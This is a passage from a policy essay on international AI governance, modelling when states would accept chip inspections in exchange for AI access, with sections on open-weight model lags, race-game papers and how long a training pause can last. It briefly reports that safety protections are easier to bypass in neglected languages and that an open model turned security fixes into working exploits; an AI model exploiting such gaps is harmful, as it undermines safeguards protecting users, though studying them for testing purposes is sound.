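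That position leaves room for some agreements. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. If the two can exchange warnings without a global body, other countries could perhaps join them, possibly with help setting up the offices they would need. But Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and an American contribution to a UN inspectorate looks very unlikely while that remains policy.

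The EU is a more plausible donor, although it offered no money in Geneva. Its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) stresses scientific evidence, timely information-sharing and risk-based rules, and offers to share Europe's experience of regulation. It also grounds AI policy in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the Group of 77's statement doesn't mention human rights. European money might therefore come with conditions that many recipients would find less acceptable than a chip register.

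Contributors to EJIL: Talk! still think universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, is the one theme from Geneva that could produce real commitments. Testing models in neglected languages would be a good place to start. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages, and that tests written with native speakers let a country check how models perform. If a fund paid Ghanaian researchers to test models in Twi, Ghana would gain expertise and other governments would learn about weaknesses that English-speaking testers had missed, without anyone having to admit a foreign inspector.

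Inspections will need a larger payment and a donor willing to make it. The UN talks may end before a donor comes forward, because the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

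## When joining is better than staying outside

A government will accept inspections only if joining leaves it better off than refusing. A simple sum can show what that takes, and why some earlier bargains attracted members while others did not. It is an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody has measured these values for a real country. It uses six quantities:

- A is the value of the promised access.
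- S is the value of the best substitute, which is the state's outside option.
- p is the chance that the provider keeps its promise.
- C is the cost of the obligations, such as inspections.
- L is the extra loss if the provider withdraws access after the state has come to depend on it.
- T is the penalty that members impose on outsiders, such as a trade limit.

A state that joins has A if the provider keeps its promise. If the provider breaks it, the state falls back on the substitute and suffers the disruption, which leaves S − L. It pays C either way. Outside the agreement it has S − T. Joining is therefore worthwhile if:

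p(A − S) + T ≥ C + (1 − p)L

Suppose a government values access at 100 and an open-weight model at 80. Inspections would set it back by 10 and losing access by 20, and outsiders face no penalty. If the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider will keep its promise, the left side is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the right side is 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12, so it joins. At 70%, the left side is 14 and the right side is 16, so it stays out.

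| What changes | Gain and cost at p = 0.9 | Gain and cost at p = 0.7 | Lowest p at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 and 12: joins | 14 and 16: stays out | 75% |
| Substitute improves: S = 90 | 9 and 12: stays out | 7 and 16: stays out | 100% |
| Outsiders pay a penalty: T = 5 | 23 and 12: joins | 19 and 16: joins | 62.5% |
| A backup softens a cut-off: L = 5 | 18 and 10.5: joins | 14 and 11.5: joins | 60% |
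| A fund covers most costs: C = 2 | 18 and 4: joins | 14 and 8: joins | 55% |

A government may depend heavily on AI and still gain little from joining, because its gain depends only on how much better the promised access is than the substitute. When the substitute improves from 80 to 90, that margin halves, and the government would join only if it were certain that the promise would be kept. The three other changes all make joining easier. An older model held locally as a backup threatens nobody and, with these numbers, lowers the trust required slightly more than a penalty on outsiders does.

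If the agreement makes the world safer, members and outsiders benefit equally, so the extra safety gives a government no reason to join rather than stay outside. Because of this free-rider problem, a government could value the extra safety at 1,000 and still refuse inspections whose burden it puts at 10.

Safety is a reason to join for a state whose own decision changes how safe the world is. Without the United States there might be no agreement, whereas Ghana's absence would change very little. If the agreement took effect only after a certain number of countries had joined, safety would also be a reason for the country that completed the number, though not for those that joined later. Neighbours can also make their restraint depend on each other's, as some parties to the nuclear treaty probably did.

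### Keeping the rules after joining

A member can also take the benefits and break the rules in secret. It has reason to comply if:

chance of detection × value of the access it would lose > gain from cheating

In the first example, a member that loses access falls from 100 to 80 and loses another 20 from the disruption, for a total loss of 40. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the expected loss is 20. That would deter a violation worth 15 but not one worth 25.

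Dependence therefore makes a government wary of signing, but gives it more to lose by cheating once it has signed. The local backup model that made joining easier would cut that loss from 40 to 25, so a 50% chance of detection would deter only violations worth less than 12.5. If the government held the weights of the newest model, a provider could withhold only later versions.

Members must also act on the violations they detect. If they cut off only half of the cheats they catch, the expected loss from cheating halves again. The gain from cheating also varies enormously. Hiding 100 chips to avoid paperwork is worth little to Kazakhstan, but a foreign developer might pay it a great deal to host a banned training project.

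### How good the open-weight substitute is

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of S. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days an open model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. In early December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In May 2026, it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months, according to its dated list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

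The lag is longer for some skills. It was about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In cyber capabilities, the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The American testing body CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to ORF Middle East. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They also cannot cover models that developers have not released.

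A lag of three or four months matters little for routine work such as translating documents, and a lower price makes the substitute more attractive. ORF Middle East reports that DeepSeek offered V4 at about one-seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

Cyber defence is different because attackers can use open models too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same open model has no advantage over such an attacker, but one with a model six months ahead might find the flaws first, so the margin A − S is probably largest in cyber defence. In May 2026, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos and should not assume it would get early access to every frontier model.

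Good figures on how much developing countries use open-weight models are scarce. Chinese models handled over 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024, but that figure covers customers in all countries. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. No foreign government can switch off this useful service, but one example is little evidence of wider use. Larger open models also need chips, electricity and engineers, so S is much lower in a country that lacks them.

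Open-weight models could also become a weaker substitute for promised access. Publishers may stop releasing their best models, either to make money or because their governments tell them to. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Existing copies would survive a ban but would gradually fall behind newer models. Promised access would then be worth more to recipients even though providers had offered nothing more, and less-capable states would have good reason to see the ban as a way to demand more from them in return for access.

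A halt on frontier training would weaken the bargain of access for oversight if it left open-weight developers free to continue. If current lags hold, those developers would match the frozen models within months, and countries would then accept very little oversight in return for access to them. Any halt therefore has to cover open-weight developers too, both to preserve the bargain and for safety.

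### Building a substitute together

Mid-sized states could also try to build frontier models jointly. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, compare this option with buying closed models, adopting open ones and supporting a national company. They conclude that only a partnership could reach the frontier and protect its members' independence at a manageable cost.

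The partnership would start far behind the United States and China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The Blueprint relies on Europe having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027.

Extending past trends, Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Twenty countries could share one such cluster for about $1 billion each, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new runs and clusters. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their projections are unreliable, and some forecasters they cite expect far higher costs.

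A partnership may find staff more easily than chips. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left their home countries long ago for jobs in California, so it counts researchers a partnership might invite, not those who would join.

A successful partnership would raise S for its members, and perhaps for countries that bought from it. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that a group of governments with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model, so the group's promises would be more believable. But in practice the partnership would train its models on American-designed chips. The US government could withhold the next generation of chips, much as it withheld Anthropic's models, so the partnership would be less independent of the United States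 than it appears.

Joint development would also give the members a frontier programme that they could offer to restrain, so they could ask for more in return. But it would make them another competitor in a race.

### What race models say about sharing technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) uses game theory to study technology sharing in return for restraint. In its model, a leading state and a laggard can each pay for research, which brings useful discoveries at random times but sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage.

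The leader and the laggard can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets technology without paying for research or risking accidents, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first.

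In some cases, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, both cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, it poses so little threat that the leader prefers to share nothing.

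Sharing technology can work where paying cash fails. If the leader pays the laggard to stop racing but shares nothing, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and prefers to resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so they never make the deal. Sharing technology prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to race again. For other values in the model, the reverse is true, and only cash works.

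Stafford and Trager mention access to models through an online service, alongside cash, as a way to compensate the laggard without sharing the underlying knowledge. The nuclear evidence suggests that hosted models are safer to share than training methods, but a recipient that never learns to build models has no threat with which to hold the provider to its promise. It would need other leverage, such as control of minerals or a large market.

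Some deals in the model hold even when the leader cannot check whether the laggard is doing secret research. For example, they hold when transformative AI is likely to be a long way off, or when accidents are frequent or damaging, because the laggard then loses more by cheating than it is likely to gain. This result depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two states, that transferred technology causes no accidents, and that if a laggard causes an accident while cheating, the accident reveals the cheating. The model also assumes that the laggard is able to race, which is much more realistic for China or a joint programme than for Ghana.

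*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), also a preliminary draft, examines when two rivals deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. Each can deploy its most powerful version now, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. Their choice depends on enmity, meaning how much each would mind the other winning.

If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will take dangerous shortcuts because it has little other chance of winning. Helping it catch up can lower the risk of a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it holds back from such shortcuts until it catches up, so the same help raises the risk.

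Making the technology slightly safer can also increase the total danger by encouraging both sides to use it sooner. In one example with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of a disaster on each attempt is below about 17%, and are more cautious if it is above about 20%. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that building trust may be a better policy than adjusting the gap. They assume that both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and that full knowledge of the technology makes it completely safe. An extension that drops the second assumption gives similar results.

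Reporting duties also have mixed effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise the risk of disaster. Rivals who learn they are close may well race harder. An inspectorate might therefore confirm that a country is below a training limit without publishing how far below.

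### How long a pause can last

An agreement that deters cheating when states sign it may not do so two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research but keep adding chips, and each side's computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed.

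At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap narrows. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader must discover the programme and respond within that time, so monitoring must become more intensive as the pause goes on.

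In Gan's main example, each country values the agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A cheat that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to make cheating no better than complying:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which is what it gains from avoiding the race. With the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that is enough for deterrence until month 18.9. Changing the assumptions moves the date a great deal:

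- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5.
- If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.
- If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after detecting a violation, the limit falls to month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement cannot start, unless monitoring is cheaper.

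Gan chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. The main example assumes that a country suffers a serious loss as soon as its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. With Gan's values, a leader that waited and restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the scenario that inspired the paper, where unrestrained development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

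Even so, the mechanism is plausible and a problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, proposes a five-year pause. Deterrence is also a weak standard if a single violation could be catastrophic, since a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

The model leaves out less-capable states, but their data centres would also grow during a pause and could host a secret project. Limits on new chips would make the agreement last longer, because Gan finds that faster growth in computing power shortens it. These limits would cost a growing economy more each year, so the benefits of joining would have to grow too.

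### The earlier cases side by side

The same quantities help compare the bargains that governments have tried or proposed. In the biological cases, a company rather than a state often decides whether to take part.

| Case | Best substitute | Penalty for staying out | Detection of cheating | Credibility of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Deals with individual suppliers | Loss of most nuclear trade, though India won an exemption | Good for declared material, weaker for secret sites | Mixed: steady but small aid, and no date for disarmament |
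| Ozone treaty | CFCs from a shrinking group of non-members | Trade limits | National reports, plus air sampling from abroad | High: a shared fund paid in stages |
| Nagoya Protocol and Cali Fund | Free sequence data and old collections | Almost none | Poor once a sample leaves the country | Low: the fund is nearly empty |
| Influenza framework | Weak, because vaccine makers need WHO's laboratories | No formal penalty | Good for shipments and payments | High for annual payments, untested for vaccines |
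| Pandemic Agreement annex | The same virus from another country, or a side deal | None agreed | Identifiers planned for sequences | Unknown, with no contracts yet |
| American chip deals | Few equally good chips | Refusal of a licence | Company reports to Washington | Low to moderate: policy changed within months |
| Anthropic's models in 2026 | Older, rival or open-weight models | None | High, because the provider sees how customers use them | Low: customers lost access without breaking a rule |
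| Proposed chip-based agreements | Open-weight models and ageing chips | No new chips, and force under MIRI's plan | Registers and inspectors, but hidden chips are hard to find | Untested, and dependent on Washington and Beijing |
| Proposed Global Fund for AI | Ordinary aid and national budgets | None | Checks on spending and results | Low until donors commit money |

The ozone treaty did well on all four counts. Its fund also reduced C almost to zero, so a developing country was better off joining even if it had only modest trust in the promise. A company can use the sequences for free whether or not it pays the Cali Fund, so A and S are equal and nothing on the left side of the sum offsets the cost of paying.

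The comparison suggests that an AI agreement would secure more oversight by guaranteeing members access to chips than by guaranteeing access to models, because members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, while anyone can copy an open model. The exceptions are cyber defence and other work where the newest model matters most.

Nine cases are too few to show which quantity matters most. They differ in many other ways, and three of them are still proposals or unfinished negotiations. The credibility ratings are also judgements, and a government that has just lost access to a model would probably give lower ones.

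### Where the sum misleads

Governments sometimes refuse offers that would leave them materially better off because they object to the status that comes with the offer. The Diffusion Rule put Poland in a lower tier than Germany, although both are American allies. Polish officials could reasonably have resented that even if they never expected to reach the cap on chips. An analyst could add the insult to C, but nobody knows how large it is before a government refuses. An analyst who chooses the number afterwards can make the sum fit any decision, so it can't be used to predict one.

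Comparing the benefits of joining and staying outside also leaves out fairness. Governments care about what others give up as well as what they receive. If American and Chinese data centres were exempt from inspection, other states might refuse to join even if their own access was unaffected. Similarly, resentment that nuclear-armed states have not disarmed makes it harder to win support for stricter nuclear inspections.

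The quantities also affect one another. A supplier that raises T by refusing to sell chips to outsiders reminds members that it could refuse them too, which may lower p. In the first example, a penalty of 5 makes a hesitant government join at p = 0.7. If the threat lowers p to 0.6, the two sides become 17 and 18, and the government stays out.

This calculation leaves out the providers' side. Frontier AI states have to decide whether a country's chip records are worth the cost of giving it access and the risk of misuse, so a small state may find the terms attractive but never receive an offer.

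Distrust between blocs is the hardest factor to account for. Two governments can assign very different values of p to the same promise, depending on whether Washington or Beijing makes it. One side can also punish a country for joining the other's arrangement, which would make T negative. A country like Kazakhstan, which belongs to both an American-led group and China's coalition, may prefer a less valuable offer that does not force it to choose.

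Distrust also weakens detection. If American inspectors reported a hidden data centre in a country friendly to China, Beijing might dismiss the evidence and keep supplying that country with chips. The compliance condition assumes that a country that cheats loses its access once inspectors catch it, but that happens only if the suppliers on both sides believe the same inspectors.
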